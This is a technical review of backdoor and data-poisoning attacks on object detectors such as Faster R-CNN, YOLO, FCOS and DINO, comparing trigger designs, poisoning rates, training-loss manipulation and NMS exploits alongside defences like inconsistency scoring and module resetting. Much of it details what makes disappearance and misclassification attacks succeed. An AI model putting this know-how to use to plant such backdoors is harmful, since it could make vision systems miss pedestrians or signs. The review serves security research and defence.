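The weakest control result came from three other blue shirts with different logos. The detector missed their wearers in 0.42%, 14.5% and 0% of frames. Ma and colleagues attribute the 14.5% to a gap in the cover samples, which included other colours but no other logos. They expect that adding other logos would fix the problem, but they did not test this. This false cloaking could expose the attack, because a detector that sometimes misses people in other blue shirts is more likely to attract attention. It could also help defenders, because near-matches to the trigger may reveal a backdoor that ordinary test photographs do not.

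### Giving the attacker control of training

In the training-control setting, Ma and colleagues kept the same small share of poisoned images but made two changes to Faster R-CNN's training.

The first change affects the backbone, the convolutional network that extracts features for both stages. For each poisoned photograph, the researchers made a copy with the wearer's whole bounding box painted over in a plain colour such as grey. They passed both versions through the backbone and added a loss that grows with the difference between the two sets of features. Training then pulls the wearer's features towards those of a blank rectangle. If this succeeds fully, the region proposal network (RPN) and the classifier that follows it both have little evidence of a person.

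The second change affects the RPN. The researchers gave the wearer a correct box, which let the training code find the anchors that fit the wearer best. These anchors would normally be positive examples of an object, but the researchers switched them to negatives, so the RPN learned to treat them as background. Unlike an unlabelled person's anchors, these always enter the training sample. By the earlier estimate, this raises the number of background examples from the wearer from less than half per pass to about four.

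With both changes, the average ASR rose from 14% to 94%, and clean mAP stayed at 79.8. ASR was lowest in one of the basketball court videos, at 83%, and in the two indoor videos where the wearer turns, at 84% and 85%. It reached 100% in the two cafeteria videos.

The two changes occurred together, so the result cannot confirm the sampling explanation. If the backbone stops producing features that look like a person, Faster R-CNN should miss the wearer however the RPN samples its anchors, so the first change alone might have been enough.

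Two further details complicate the comparison. In the controlled runs, every training batch contained either only poisoned images or only clean ones, so some weight updates came entirely from photographs of the trigger. The paper does not specify whether the run with poisoned data alone used the same batching. It also does not specify what label the second stage received for the wearer. If the classifier also used the correct box, it was still learning to classify the wearer as a person, and the cloaking must have come from the backbone or the RPN. If the classifier learned "background" instead, it may also have contributed.

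Two more runs, each with only one of the changes, would show which one mattered. A more direct test of the sampling explanation would be to keep the loss unchanged, delete the box as before, and include the wearer's anchors in every sample.

Ma and colleagues report colour and logo tests in the one-stage part of the study, but no equivalent for the 94% version of Faster R-CNN. This gap matters because pulling the features of one blue shirt towards a blank rectangle could easily affect similar shirts. The unchanged mAP is weak evidence against such an effect, for the same reason that it did not reveal the backdoor.

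### The same shirt with a false label

A related paper from the same team, *TransCAB* (2023), helps narrow down what Faster R-CNN was resisting. It uses the same T-shirt but disguises the poisoned photographs. They look correctly labelled to a human reviewer, and the wearer appears only when the training software shrinks them to the detector's input size. The detector therefore trains on much the same data as before, in which the wearer has either no box or a box with the wrong class.

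For misclassification, the attacker's label was "dining table", and the order of the detectors reversed. Faster R-CNN reached an ASR of about 93% with 20 poisoned images, or 0.14% of the training set. YOLOv4 needed more poisoned images, and CenterNet's ASR was still below 80% with 0.5% of the training set poisoned.

Faster R-CNN can therefore learn to recognise this shirt from 20 photographs, so its resistance to more than 500 photographs of unlabelled wearers must have to do with how it learns from missing boxes. The 93% may include some wearers whom the model also labelled "person".

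*TransCAB* attributes the reversal to the balance between positive and negative examples. In a one-stage detector, negatives greatly outnumber positives. A wearer without a box appears in many negatives, which helps cloaking, while a wearer with a false label appears only in the scarcer positives. Faster R-CNN samples positives and negatives more evenly, so a false label has more influence.

This explanation accounts for both results, but it relies on a different part of the network for each. The RPN does not distinguish a person from a dining table, so for misclassification the relevant balance has to be in the second stage. *TransCAB* does not separate the stages or vary the sampling ratio to see whether the ASR changes with it.

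### Other differences between the detectors

Ma and colleagues trained the detectors with different recipes. Both YOLO models started from weights trained for detection on COCO, took 416 × 416 pixel images, and trained for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) with part of the network frozen and 50 with none of it frozen. CenterNet, which the team also used to test whether the backdoor survives transfer learning, started from a backbone trained only to classify images. It took 512 × 512 images and had 150 unfrozen epochs. Faster R-CNN took 600 × 600 images and had 100 unfrozen epochs, but the paper does not specify the detector's starting weights.

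These differences probably don't explain a gap of more than 80 points. CenterNet differs from the YOLO models in pretraining, input size and schedule, yet all three ended up within about a point of each other. Faster R-CNN's schedule was between theirs in length, and its larger images should have made the bear easier to detect. General weakness doesn't explain the gap either, because Faster R-CNN's clean mAP was higher than CenterNet's, though lower than both YOLO models'.

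The close agreement among the one-stage detectors is weak evidence that they are equally susceptible, because with more than 500 poisoned images all three are near 100% ASR, which leaves no room for a difference to show. *TransCAB* used far fewer images. At its smallest dose, it gave YOLOv4 and CenterNet the same 20 cloaking images at the same input size of 512 × 512, and the average ASR was 95% for YOLOv4 and 36% for CenterNet. With about 70 images, both reached 98%. A study that had used only 20 images might therefore have classed CenterNet as fairly resistant.

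ASR also depends on the choice of images. In *TransCAB*, YOLOv4's ASR was 59% with one random set of 20 images and 94% with another. The first set had more people with their backs to the camera. Ma and colleagues used the same images for all four detectors, which is the right way to compare them, but they report only one result per detector and one main poisoning rate. Plotting ASR against the number of poisoned images would show whether Faster R-CNN resists cloaking altogether or whether the attack only needs more poisoned images.

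One two-stage model also cannot represent the whole family. Faster R-CNN differs from the other three detectors in its proposals, sampling and classification loss, and the experiment does not show which of these differences protected it. The study included no transformer detector, so it does not show how DETR or DINO would respond to the shirt. The Faster R-CNN result has some independent support. Dunnett and colleagues pasted blue squares onto traffic signs and made Faster R-CNN miss only about 4% of those signs by deleting boxes, but about 95% when they also controlled the training loss.

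## The same attacks on FCOS, Faster R-CNN, YOLOv5 and DINO

The T-shirt experiment used one trigger, one victim class and one main amount of poisoned data. When other researchers changed these, Faster R-CNN was not always the resistant design. In the first published comparison, attacks made it miss objects more easily than the other detector tested.

### The first comparisons

In 2022, Chan and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 by pasting a small, half-transparent chessboard pattern into images from PASCAL VOC and COCO. With "person" as the target class, the attacks relabelled other objects as people, made people disappear, or created people who weren't there. The table gives their attack success rates (ASR) in per cent.

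| Attack | Images poisoned | Faster R-CNN, VOC | YOLOv3, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 10% | 98.1 | 98.3 | 95.4 | 95.8 |
| Misclassification, one trigger per object | 30% | 88.2 | 75.7 | 62.8 | 59.4 |
| Misclassification, one trigger per image | 30% | 61.5 | 75.7 | 47.4 | 48.5 |
| Disappearance | 20% | 67.3 | 55.3 | 80.0 | 57.4 |

Generation attacks succeeded easily on both detectors, probably because the network only has to recognise the trigger. In disappearance attacks, the trigger has to cancel the features of a real person. Faster R-CNN was more susceptible to these, by 12 points on VOC and 23 on COCO. Clean detectors lost fewer than 5% of people when the trigger was present, so occlusion alone does not explain the disappearances.

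In the T-shirt experiment, by contrast, Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in 14% of frames and YOLOv3 in 98%. The amount of poisoning may explain part of the reversal. Chan and colleagues poisoned a fifth of the training images and deleted every person from each one, while the T-shirt team poisoned under 4% and deleted one person per image. When Chan and colleagues targeted sheep and poisoned only 1% of the images, the ASR on Faster R-CNN fell to 37%.

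The score threshold may also affect the results. Chan and colleagues counted a person as undetected once the score fell below 0.5. A trigger that lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.4 succeeds under that rule but fails if the tester accepts any box that scores above 0.05.

In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) tried to make detectors miss objects of any class. They put a white patch on the centre of an object, covering 1% of its box, and shrank the labelled box to zero width and height. With a poisoning rate of 5%, they attacked Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector TOOD, and Sparse R-CNN, which refines a fixed set of learned proposals and matches them one-to-one with objects, much as DETR does.

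The measure of success was the fall in mAP on COCO images with a patch on every object. On these images, a clean Faster R-CNN scored 35.2 and a backdoored one 10.6. The scores fell from 39.2 to 13.5 for TOOD and from 35.7 to 7.7 for Sparse R-CNN. On ordinary images, each backdoored detector lost a point or less. The attack seemed to work on all three designs.

### How a detector can lose its mAP and still see the object

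Dunnett and colleagues repeated this attack in January 2026 and counted the objects each detector missed. On patched COCO images, FCOS had an mAP of only 4.9 but still detected 71% of the triggered objects. Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 3.8 and detected 56%. Only DINO missed nearly all of them, detecting 2% with an mAP of 0.2.

Stray boxes can produce this gap. Suppose 100 photographs each show one dog with a trigger. The detector finds 70 of the dogs, but around each one it also reports nine badly placed boxes labelled "dog", with similar scores. Only one box in ten is right, so precision stays near 0.10 until recall reaches 0.70, and the average precision is about 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07. A tester who looks only at this figure would conclude that the detector misses nearly all the dogs, although it misses only 30% of them.

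The two measures also use different test images. Luo and colleagues' measure uses images with a trigger on every object, while Dunnett and colleagues computed ASR with a trigger on one object at a time. Neighbouring triggers could therefore account for some of the lost mAP.

The re-test did not exactly repeat the original experiment. Dunnett and colleagues give the original poisoning rate as 25%, whereas Luo and colleagues report 5%. Faster R-CNN's mAP on clean images fell from 37.0 to 20.4 in the re-test, compared with a drop of half a point in the original. But a higher poisoning rate should help the attacker, so it is unlikely to explain why so many objects remained visible.

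### One blue square on two datasets

The re-test was part of the broadest controlled comparison of detector designs. Dunnett and colleagues used a blue square as the trigger. Its sides were a tenth as long as the object's shorter side, up to 24 pixels, and they excluded objects too small for a 4-pixel square. They trained FCOS, Faster R-CNN and DINO on both COCO and the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, which contains street photographs with labelled signs. They trained YOLOv5 only on the Mapillary dataset.

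For disappearance, they deleted the boxes of triggered objects, a variant they call UBA Box. For misclassification, they used Chan and colleagues' relabelling. The next table shows, in percentages, how often each detector missed a triggered object after the deletion attack (ASR) and how often it still reported the correct class after the relabelling attack (TDR, the true detection rate). The sign results are averages over three fixed trigger layouts, because random positions weakened most of the attacks.

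| Detector | Deletion, COCO: ASR | Deletion, signs: ASR | Relabelling, COCO: TDR | Relabelling, signs: TDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 35 | 59 | 76 | 34 |
| Faster R-CNN | 40 | 4 | 45 | 86 |
| YOLOv5 | not tested | 65 | not tested | 3 |
| DINO | 97 | 94 | 58 | 6 |

DINO was the only detector that reliably learned disappearance from deleted boxes. The attack lowered its clean mAP from 50.4 to 38.0 on COCO, and by only 3 points on signs. Even 38.0 is slightly better than the 37.0 of a clean Faster R-CNN, so poor general accuracy does not explain why DINO missed 97% of medium and large objects.

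Deletion barely worked on Faster R-CNN with signs, but the poisoning still lowered the detector's clean mAP from 55.3 to 50.4.

The 35% and 40% on COCO are harder to interpret without a miss rate for clean detectors, because FCOS and Faster R-CNN may have missed some of those objects even without a backdoor. Ordinary misses are probably a small problem on signs, because Faster R-CNN had an ASR of 0% after one failed attack there.

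How the attacker removes a label can affect ASR as much as the choice of detector. When the attacker shrank boxes to zero size instead of deleting them, DINO's ASR on signs dropped from 94% to 28%. A zero-size box is still a labelled object, so Hungarian matching pairs it with a query, which is then trained to predict the original class. This probably weakens the attack, but it doesn't explain why DINO's ASR was 98% with the same labels on COCO.

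### Misclassification and the label that stays

Relabelling worked on every detector when judged by ASR alone. The attacker's class appeared on more than 99% of triggered objects in COCO and on 93% to 97% of triggered signs. The detectors differed in how often they still predicted the correct class as well. Faster R-CNN did so for 86% of the triggered signs, and YOLOv5 for 3%.

Some of this gap may come from the score at which a box counts as a detection. The standard PyTorch version of Faster R-CNN reports boxes with scores as low as 0.05, while the PyTorch version of FCOS starts at 0.2. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, the follow-up paper by Dunnett and colleagues, uses each model's own confidence threshold. If their January paper did the same, a leftover "stop sign" box with a score of 0.1 would have counted against the attack on Faster R-CNN but not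 on FCOS. The low threshold would also make Faster R-CNN look more resistant to disappearance. Plotting TDR against the score threshold for each detector would show whether the thresholds explain part of the gap.

The older results also suggest that Faster R-CNN does not always produce double labels. When Chan and colleagues scored it on triggered COCO images against the original labels, its mAP was 5.3, compared with 36.1 on clean images. False "person" boxes do not lower the average precision of other classes, so the detector had probably stopped predicting most of the original labels on these images. Chan and colleagues had put a trigger on every object in a poisoned image and relabelled them all, whereas Dunnett and colleagues poisoned one object per image, so the detector had to learn which object the trigger belonged to. This is harder to learn, but more useful to an attacker who wants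 to alter a single sign.

### DINO's double labels on COCO

The idea that one-to-one matching concentrates the poisoned label fits DINO's results on signs better than its 58% on COCO. DINO used the same matching rule on both datasets, so the rule alone can't explain the difference.

One possible explanation is the amount of training. Dunnett and colleagues trained on signs for 50 epochs and found that raising the poisoning rate removed double labels from DINO and YOLOv5. DINO may need to train on many relabelled objects before it stops predicting the old class, and it may not have had enough of them on COCO. If so, matching determines whether a detector can drop the old label, but even a detector that can will do so only after training on enough poisoned objects.

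Alternatively, an unmatched query on the same object may still predict the old class, because focal loss barely corrects scores that are already low. A single query could also predict both classes, because DINO scores each class separately.

Researchers could distinguish these cases by recording which query produces the leftover label. If the matched query usually produces it, concentrating the loss on that query was not enough. If another query usually does, the explanation also needs to cover what happens to queries that the poisoned label never reaches.

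### Poisoning the background

In *Attacking by Aligning*, Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023) made detectors miss objects without changing any labels. They scattered five small patches of random noise across the background of each poisoned COCO image, so the detector learned to associate the patch with background. When the patch later appeared on an object, the detector often treated the object as background too. Checking the labels would not reveal the attack, although the patches were visible in the images.

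This attack, usually called Align, reached an ASR of 93.5% on YOLOv3, 85.9% on YOLOv8, 77.0% on Faster R-CNN and 50.7% on DETR. These figures understate the gap between the YOLO models and the other two, because Cheng and colleagues poisoned 10% of the images for the YOLO models and 100% for the others. In a separate run with every image poisoned, the attack reached 99.5% on YOLOv3.

Cheng and colleagues tested only objects that the same detector had found without the patch, so ordinary misses could not inflate the result. However, they made the test easier for the attack by keeping the patch the same size in training and testing. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated Align with their blue square at a fixed size, they got 62% on Faster R-CNN, 56% on FCOS and 51% on DINO. When they scaled the square to fit each object, as the apparent size of a real sticker changes with distance, the figures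 fell to 38%, 33% and 32%.

Training with background triggers of random sizes fixed most of this. ASR rose to 62% on Faster R-CNN, 55% on FCOS and 80% on DINO, though DINO's clean mAP fell by 12 points.

With a fixed trigger size, the transformer detector was the hardest to fool in both studies, but DINO was the easiest to fool when the attack deleted boxes. Matching cannot directly explain the results for Align, because that attack never gives a triggered object a false label. The detector learns from patches on backgrounds such as walls and grass, and the attacker relies on it to generalize to a patch on an object such as a dog, so a detector that learns quickly from false labels can still be slow to generalize in this way.

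### A penalty that works on all four detectors

BadDet+, Dunnett and colleagues' own attack, adds a term to the training loss that penalizes the triggered object's correct class, so the attacker must control training. The penalty is strong while the score for that class is above a chosen threshold and fades once it falls below. The ordinary loss then trains the detector to predict the attacker's class in misclassification attacks and background in disappearance attacks.

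The penalty in BadDet+ bypasses the matching rule, and the differences between detectors mostly disappear under this attack. This would be expected if those differences come largely from how each detector passes on a poisoned label.

| Detector | Disappearance, COCO: ASR | Disappearance, signs: ASR | Misclassification, COCO: TDR | Misclassification, signs: TDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 97 | 94 | 3 | 7 |
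| Faster R-CNN | 98 | 95 | 3 | 4 |
| YOLOv5 | not tested | 93 | not tested | 8 |
| DINO | 98 | 98 | 2 | 2 |

For misclassification, plain relabelling beat BadDet+ only on YOLOv5, with an ASR of 97% against 92% and a TDR of 3% against 8%. Dunnett and colleagues suggest that BadDet+'s penalty duplicates the effect of binary cross-entropy and drives scores to extremes. They had to set the penalty a thousand times weaker for YOLOv5 than for the other detectors to keep a reasonable balance between attack success and clean accuracy.

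Besides adding the penalty, BadDet+ poisoned 50% of the images, more than most of the older attacks, and fine-tuned a finished clean detector on the poisoned data. Starting from a good detector may help to preserve clean accuracy. The strength of the penalty hardly mattered for FCOS and DINO, and without a run that uses the same recipe but no penalty, it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the penalty.

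Using a blue square somewhat understated the attack's success. Dunnett and colleagues also tried green, red, yellow and multi-coloured squares at random positions on signs. For disappearance in FCOS, the ASR was 84% with blue and between 93% and 96% with the others. Blue was also the weakest colour for DINO. Only the multi-coloured square noticeably reduced clean accuracy, lowering DINO's mAP in the misclassification test by about 4 points compared with blue. Dunnett and colleagues think the detail in such a small pattern is hard to learn.

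### More poison and lost accuracy

On signs, again with random trigger positions, poisoning more images only partly made up for an attacker's inability to change the training code. Deleting more boxes raised the ASR but lowered clean mAP, and no amount of poisoning matched BadDet+. Relabelling more signs eventually stopped DINO and YOLOv5 from producing double labels, but FCOS and Faster R-CNN still produced them when every image with a large enough sign was poisoned.

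BadDet+ also needed a lot of poisoned data. Its disappearance ASR rose steadily as the poisoned share went from 1% to 30%, and peaked between 30% and 75%. These shares are far larger than in the T-shirt experiment, and a victim who looked through the training images would constantly see blue squares. Poisoning on this scale is more plausible from a dishonest training provider than from someone who slips a few images into a public dataset.

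Dunnett and colleagues conclude that disappearance attacks require control of training, not just poisoned data. Their own results for DINO contradict this as a general rule. On signs with fixed trigger positions, deleting boxes gave an ASR of 94% and lowered clean mAP by 3 points, compared with 98% and 6 points for BadDet+. An attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed might well prefer the simpler attack. The conclusion holds much better for FCOS and Faster R-CNN, where BadDet+ was far more effective and also reduced clean accuracy less.

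The losses also affect how well an ordinary accuracy test would expose the backdoor. On COCO, BadDet+ lowered mAP by about 1 point for FCOS and Faster R-CNN, which a user could easily attribute to a slightly worse training run. It lowered DINO's by about 6 points. A user who knew DINO's published score would probably notice, but a user training on private data would have no published score to compare against.

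### Newer YOLO models and DETR

YOLOv5 dates from 2020, and its 65% on signs may not generalize to newer YOLO models or other triggers. *CIS-BA* used an arrangement of objects as the trigger, a person holding an umbrella overhead, and changed only the labels of photographs that already contained that arrangement. There were 1,779 such COCO images, or 1.5% of the training set. When trained on labels with the boxes of people under umbrellas deleted, YOLOv3 missed such a person in 99.7% of frames across six test videos, and YOLOv8 in 98.8%. Neither lost more than 0.3 points of clean mAP in this disappearance test.

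Like FCOS, YOLOv8 uses no anchors, has separate branches for classes and boxes, and matches each object to several predictions. Yet it learned the disappearance attack almost perfectly from a small amount of poisoned data. Its loss may have helped, since it uses binary cross-entropy where FCOS uses focal loss. The trigger probably helped more, because an umbrella is much larger than a 24-pixel square. The detector also had to suppress only one class. Separating these influences would require training FCOS on the umbrella images.

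Two other papers cover other models but don't help to rank them. *ShrinkBox* (2025) attacked YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 on KITTI, a set of driving photographs, by shrinking the boxes around cars to mislead a system that estimates their distance. The cars are still detected, so its success rates are not comparable with those of attacks that make objects disappear. *DETOUR* attacked DETR on COCO, using a real mug seen from many angles as the trigger, but included no one-stage or two-stage detector.

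### FCOS as an awkward one-stage detector

"One-stage" is not a useful category here, because FCOS and YOLOv5 are both one-stage detectors but responded differently. After relabelling on signs, FCOS kept the correct class on 34% of objects and YOLOv5 on 3%, much closer to DINO's 6%. On COCO, FCOS resembled Faster R-CNN in the deletion attack, and it kept more correct labels than Faster R-CNN did.

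Morph, another attack in the comparison, also worked better on YOLOv5 and DINO than on FCOS and Faster R-CNN. It pastes extra objects carrying the trigger into empty parts of a scene. On signs with fixed triggers, its disappearance version had an ASR of 13% on both FCOS and Faster R-CNN, but 54% on YOLOv5 and 64% on DINO. In the misclassification version, FCOS and Faster R-CNN each kept the correct label on 84% of signs, while YOLOv5 kept it on 31% and DINO on 42%. The disappearance attack also cut the clean mAP of YOLOv5 and DINO by more than 15 points, so part of their higher ASR may come from a general loss of accuracy rather than the backdoor.

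FCOS often behaves like a two-stage detector, but not when the attacker deletes boxes on signs. In that attack, it missed 59% of triggered objects, close to YOLOv5's 65% and far from Faster R-CNN's 4%. The number of stages is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will respond to poisoned labels, and a result for YOLO should be tested on FCOS before it is assumed to apply.

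## Where a trigger acts in the proposal and box-filtering stages

When a backdoored Faster R-CNN misses a pedestrian in a trigger T-shirt, its output doesn't show which part of the detector failed. The region proposal network (RPN) may never have proposed a box around the pedestrian, or the second stage may have classified a good box as background. The backbone that feeds both stages may have produced features that no longer resemble those of a person. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) may also have removed a correct box. A defender would want to know which of these happened, because replacing one faulty part takes less work than retraining the whole detector.

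### Telling the stages apart

Misclassification is easier to trace to a stage. In *TransCAB*, a T-shirt trigger made the detector label people as dining tables. The RPN doesn't distinguish classes, so it must still have proposed the wearer, and the second stage must have assigned the false class.

To locate the cause of a disappearance, a researcher could first check whether any of the 300 proposals that reach the second stage has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the triggered object. If none does, the fault lies in the RPN or the backbone. If some do and the second stage labels them "background", the RPN worked correctly.

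The backbone is harder to isolate because, in Ren and colleagues' design, the RPN and the second stage share its convolutional layers. The trigger always passes through those layers. Even a clean backbone represents a blue shirt with a bear on it, which is enough for a backdoored second stage to respond to it. Finding traces of the trigger in the shared features therefore doesn't mean that the attacker changed the backbone. A stricter test, more direct than the published evidence, would freeze the suspect backbone, train a new RPN and a new second stage on clean images, and check whether the trigger still works.

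### Scoring the disagreement between two modules

In *Towards Robust Object Detection*, Zhang and Liang (2024) expected a backdoor in one module to make the RPN and the second stage give inconsistent outputs. They trained four two-stage detectors on COCO with the zero-size-box attack described earlier, which puts a white patch on 5% of the training images to make the detectors miss objects.

For each proposal, they compute

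s = |r − p|

where r is the RPN's score and p is the second stage's. Suppose the RPN gives our pedestrian 0.95. Without the trigger, the second stage gives "person" 0.90, so s = 0.05. With the trigger, its highest class score drops to 0.10, and s = 0.85. Zhang and Liang discard small differences, average the rest, and flag the detector if the average exceeds 0.58.

| Detector | Clean average | Backdoored average |
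|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Faster R-CNN with FPN (features at several scales) | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Double-Head R-CNN | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All eight averages fall on the correct side of the threshold, but two by only 0.03. Each average covers five training runs, so individual clean detectors may have crossed the threshold. The clean averages are high because the two stages often disagree in a clean detector too. The RPN proposes shop windows and lamp posts that belong to none of the 80 classes, and the second stage rejects them.

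The score can detect a backdoor only if one stage still works. If the trigger lowers the RPN's score to 0.05 and the second stage's to 0.04, the difference is 0.01 and the detector appears normal. The training-control attack on the T-shirt wearer would probably produce this pattern, since it changed both the shared features and the RPN. A confident misclassification could also go undetected. If the second stage gives "potted plant" 0.90, the difference is again 0.05, assuming that p is the highest score for any class.

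A more practical problem is that the algorithm needs images that already contain the trigger. Someone who has just downloaded a detector doesn't have any, and someone who does could count the objects it misses. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* also criticises the repair method for requiring backdoor data.

### Resetting the suspect module

To repair the detector, Zhang and Liang reset the suspect module's weights to random values and fine-tuned the whole detector on clean images. They compared this with fine-tuning without first resetting any weights. The table gives average precision (AP) on a scale from 0 to 1.

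| Detector | Triggered: before | Triggered: fine-tuned | Triggered: reset | Clean: before | Clean: fine-tuned | Clean: reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.088 | 0.149 | 0.285 | 0.337 | 0.281 | 0.285 |
| Faster R-CNN with FPN | 0.095 | 0.149 | 0.291 | 0.367 | 0.308 | 0.291 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.098 | 0.164 | 0.301 | 0.373 | 0.313 | 0.301 |
| Double-Head R-CNN | 0.105 | 0.171 | 0.318 | 0.384 | 0.323 | 0.318 |

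On triggered images, plain fine-tuning raised Faster R-CNN's AP from 0.088 to 0.149, and the reset raised it to 0.285. Part of the gain came from randomly changing colours and flipping images during fine-tuning. But on the FPN version the reset reached 0.262 without either, so the reset probably accounted for most of the gain.

After the reset, every detector scores exactly the same on clean and triggered images, both in AP and in the study's five other AP measures, which makes 24 identical pairs. Zhang and Liang conclude that the reset module had contained the backdoor. An error in the table or the evaluation seems more likely, because a patch in the middle of every object should change at least a few detections. The FPN detector's AP at an IoU threshold of 0.75 also appears as 0.317 in one table and 0.297 in another, so the 0.285 on triggered images is uncertain.

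The repair also lowered AP on clean images by 5 to 8 points, more than the "less than 4%" stated in the abstract, though plain fine-tuning lowered it by about 6 points.

Even if the numbers are right, they are weak evidence of where the backdoor was. The difference |r − p| is the same whichever module contains the backdoor, so it cannot be used to choose which one to reset. Zhang and Liang use a backdoor in the second-stage classifier as their example, but they do not report which module they reset in each detector, and they did not try resetting the other one. Resetting any large part of a network makes it relearn from clean images, which could weaken a backdoor elsewhere, especially as the fine-tuning updated every module.

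Stray boxes lower AP even when the detector still finds the object, so some of the recovery in AP after the repair may come from removing those boxes.

### A retest on 144 detectors

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues tested the inconsistency score on 144 Faster R-CNN models. For each attack and dataset, they compared 18 backdoored models with 18 clean ones. The triggers affect every object in the scene.

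They report accuracy and AUROC, which is the probability that a random backdoored model gets a higher score than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Attack | Accuracy, VOC | AUROC, VOC | Accuracy, COCO | AUROC, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappearance | 89% | 0.79 | 78% | 0.60 |
| Misclassification | 86% | 0.91 | 58% | 0.40 |
| False objects | 50% | 0.00 | 50% | 0.00 |

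The accuracies are inflated because Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the models they were testing. The score worked moderately well for disappearance attacks, which it was designed to detect. For misclassification attacks on COCO, it flagged two-thirds of the clean models as backdoored.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to these attacks corrupting both box prediction and classification, which removes the disagreement between modules. That doesn't quite fit an AUROC of 0.00, because an uninformative score would give an AUROC near 0.5. At 0.00, every backdoored model scored lower than every clean one, so the two stages agreed unusually well in the backdoored models. A detector trained to report objects everywhere may have a second stage that rejects fewer of the RPN's proposals. A defender who knew the attack could reverse the rule, but the reversed rule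 would fail on disappearance attacks.

### Evidence about the backbone

A backbone can carry a backdoor by itself. In *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (2023), the attackers put one into ImageNet classifiers, and COCO detectors built on those classifiers inherited it.

It is less clear how much a poisoned backbone adds to the effect of poisoned labels. In *SSL-OTA*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2024) trained Faster R-CNN to label people carrying a small coloured square as dogs, at a 0.5% poisoning rate. On VOC, the attack success rate (ASR) was 72.6% with an ordinary pretrained backbone and 86.6% with one that already contained the backdoor. On COCO, it rose only from 70.0% to 70.3%.

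Unlike the other backbone, the backdoored one had come from a COCO detector that the attackers trained. It also raised clean mAP on VOC by 2 points, so better features may explain some of the gain. The COCO result suggests that poisoned labels can implant most of the backdoor without a compromised backbone.

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) gives a hint about how triggers make objects disappear. In its activation maps, which highlight the image regions that most influence a detector, activity faded around the trigger and moved to distant regions. The trigger can also affect many of the roughly 17,100 anchors in Faster R-CNN at once. Both fit a change in the shared features better than a late decision by the classifier, but activation maps depend heavily on which layer the researcher examines.

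Repair experiments suggest that the trigger acts in the later layers. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* compared repairing the whole detector with repairing only the layers after the backbone. Leaving the backbone unchanged lowered the ASR substantially further on YOLOv5 and slightly further on FCOS, but made little difference on DINO. The later layers can evidently learn to ignore a trigger that the backbone still represents. The comparison included no two-stage detector, so where the trigger acts in disappearance attacks on Faster R-CNN remains an open question.

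### How NMS chooses between overlapping boxes

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) selects which of the network's candidate boxes the user sees. It has no trained weights, so poisoning cannot change it, but a backdoor can change the candidates. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (Qian, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes how backdoor training of YOLOv5 increases the number of boxes around a triggered object that match the attacker's label and reduces the number that match the true one.

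Suppose a misclassification trigger leaves three candidates on our pedestrian. All are 100 × 200 pixels:

- Box A says "potted plant" with a score of 0.80.
- Box B says "person" with 0.60 and lies 10 pixels to the right of A.
- Box C says "person" with 0.45 and lies 40 pixels to the right of A.

The IoU is 0.82 between A and B, 0.54 between B and C, and 0.43 between A and C. The NMS threshold is 0.5.

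If NMS treats each class separately, neither B nor C can remove A. B still removes C, so the user sees both "potted plant" and "person", the double labels described earlier.

Some systems run class-agnostic NMS, which compares overlapping boxes regardless of class. NMS then removes B because it overlaps the higher-scoring A. C remains because it overlaps A too little, and B is no longer there to suppress it. The user still sees a "person", but with a lower score and a less accurate box.

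The true detection rate (TDR) therefore depends partly on the NMS setting. Without C, class-agnostic NMS would have removed the correct label and made the same backdoor look more effective. NMS makes disappearance attacks harder, because once the attacker suppresses the best box on a person, that box no longer causes NMS to remove the next-best one.

### Phantom and the hidden box

*Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, CVPR, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this competition between boxes. The trigger is two ordinary objects overlapping in the camera's view, such as a person standing in front of a sheep, and neither needs a sticker or a special shirt.

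For misclassification, the attacker adds a false "dog" box to the labels of each poisoned sheep, slightly to the right of the correct box. An extra term in the training loss then pushes the person's score above the sheep's, and the sheep's above the dog's. The attacker therefore has to control training, although there are at most a tenth as many poisoned images as clean ones.

Suppose all three boxes are 200 pixels wide and have the same height and vertical position in the image. The table shows how class-agnostic NMS with a threshold of 0.5 would process them.

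| Box | Horizontal position | Score | Sheep alone | Person in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50 to 250 | 0.95 | absent | kept |
| Sheep | 100 to 300 | 0.90 | kept | deleted by "person" (IoU 0.60) |
| Dog | 150 to 350 | 0.70 | deleted by "sheep" (IoU 0.60) | kept (IoU with "person" 0.33) |

When the sheep is alone, NMS keeps its correct box and deletes the hidden "dog" box. When the person is present, NMS deletes the "sheep" box because of the "person" box, and the "dog" box survives, as box C did, because the box that would have suppressed it is gone. The network produces the same sheep and dog boxes in both cases, so the error in the second case arises in NMS.

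Other versions of the attack change the extra labels. The supplement to *Phantom* gives results for YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLOv11 and YOLOv12. This table shows the range across the four on COCO, with the change in the victim class's average precision from a clean detector.

| Version | Boxes added to the victim | ASR, per cent | Change in victim's AP, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | one with the target class | 81.5 to 89.2 | −0.5 to +1.3 |
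| Misplaced box | one with the victim's class | 78.5 to 83.1 | −12.1 to −10.5 |
| False object | one of each | 78.5 to 89.2 | −19.3 to −15.0 |
| Disappearance | none | 81.5 to 87.7 | −2.1 to +0.4 |

On VOC, the ASR ranged from 90.7% to 98.0%. Huo and colleagues also demonstrated the attack outdoors. In one version, a detector labelled a pedestrian "pizza" when the person overlapped a car; in another, it missed the pedestrian entirely.

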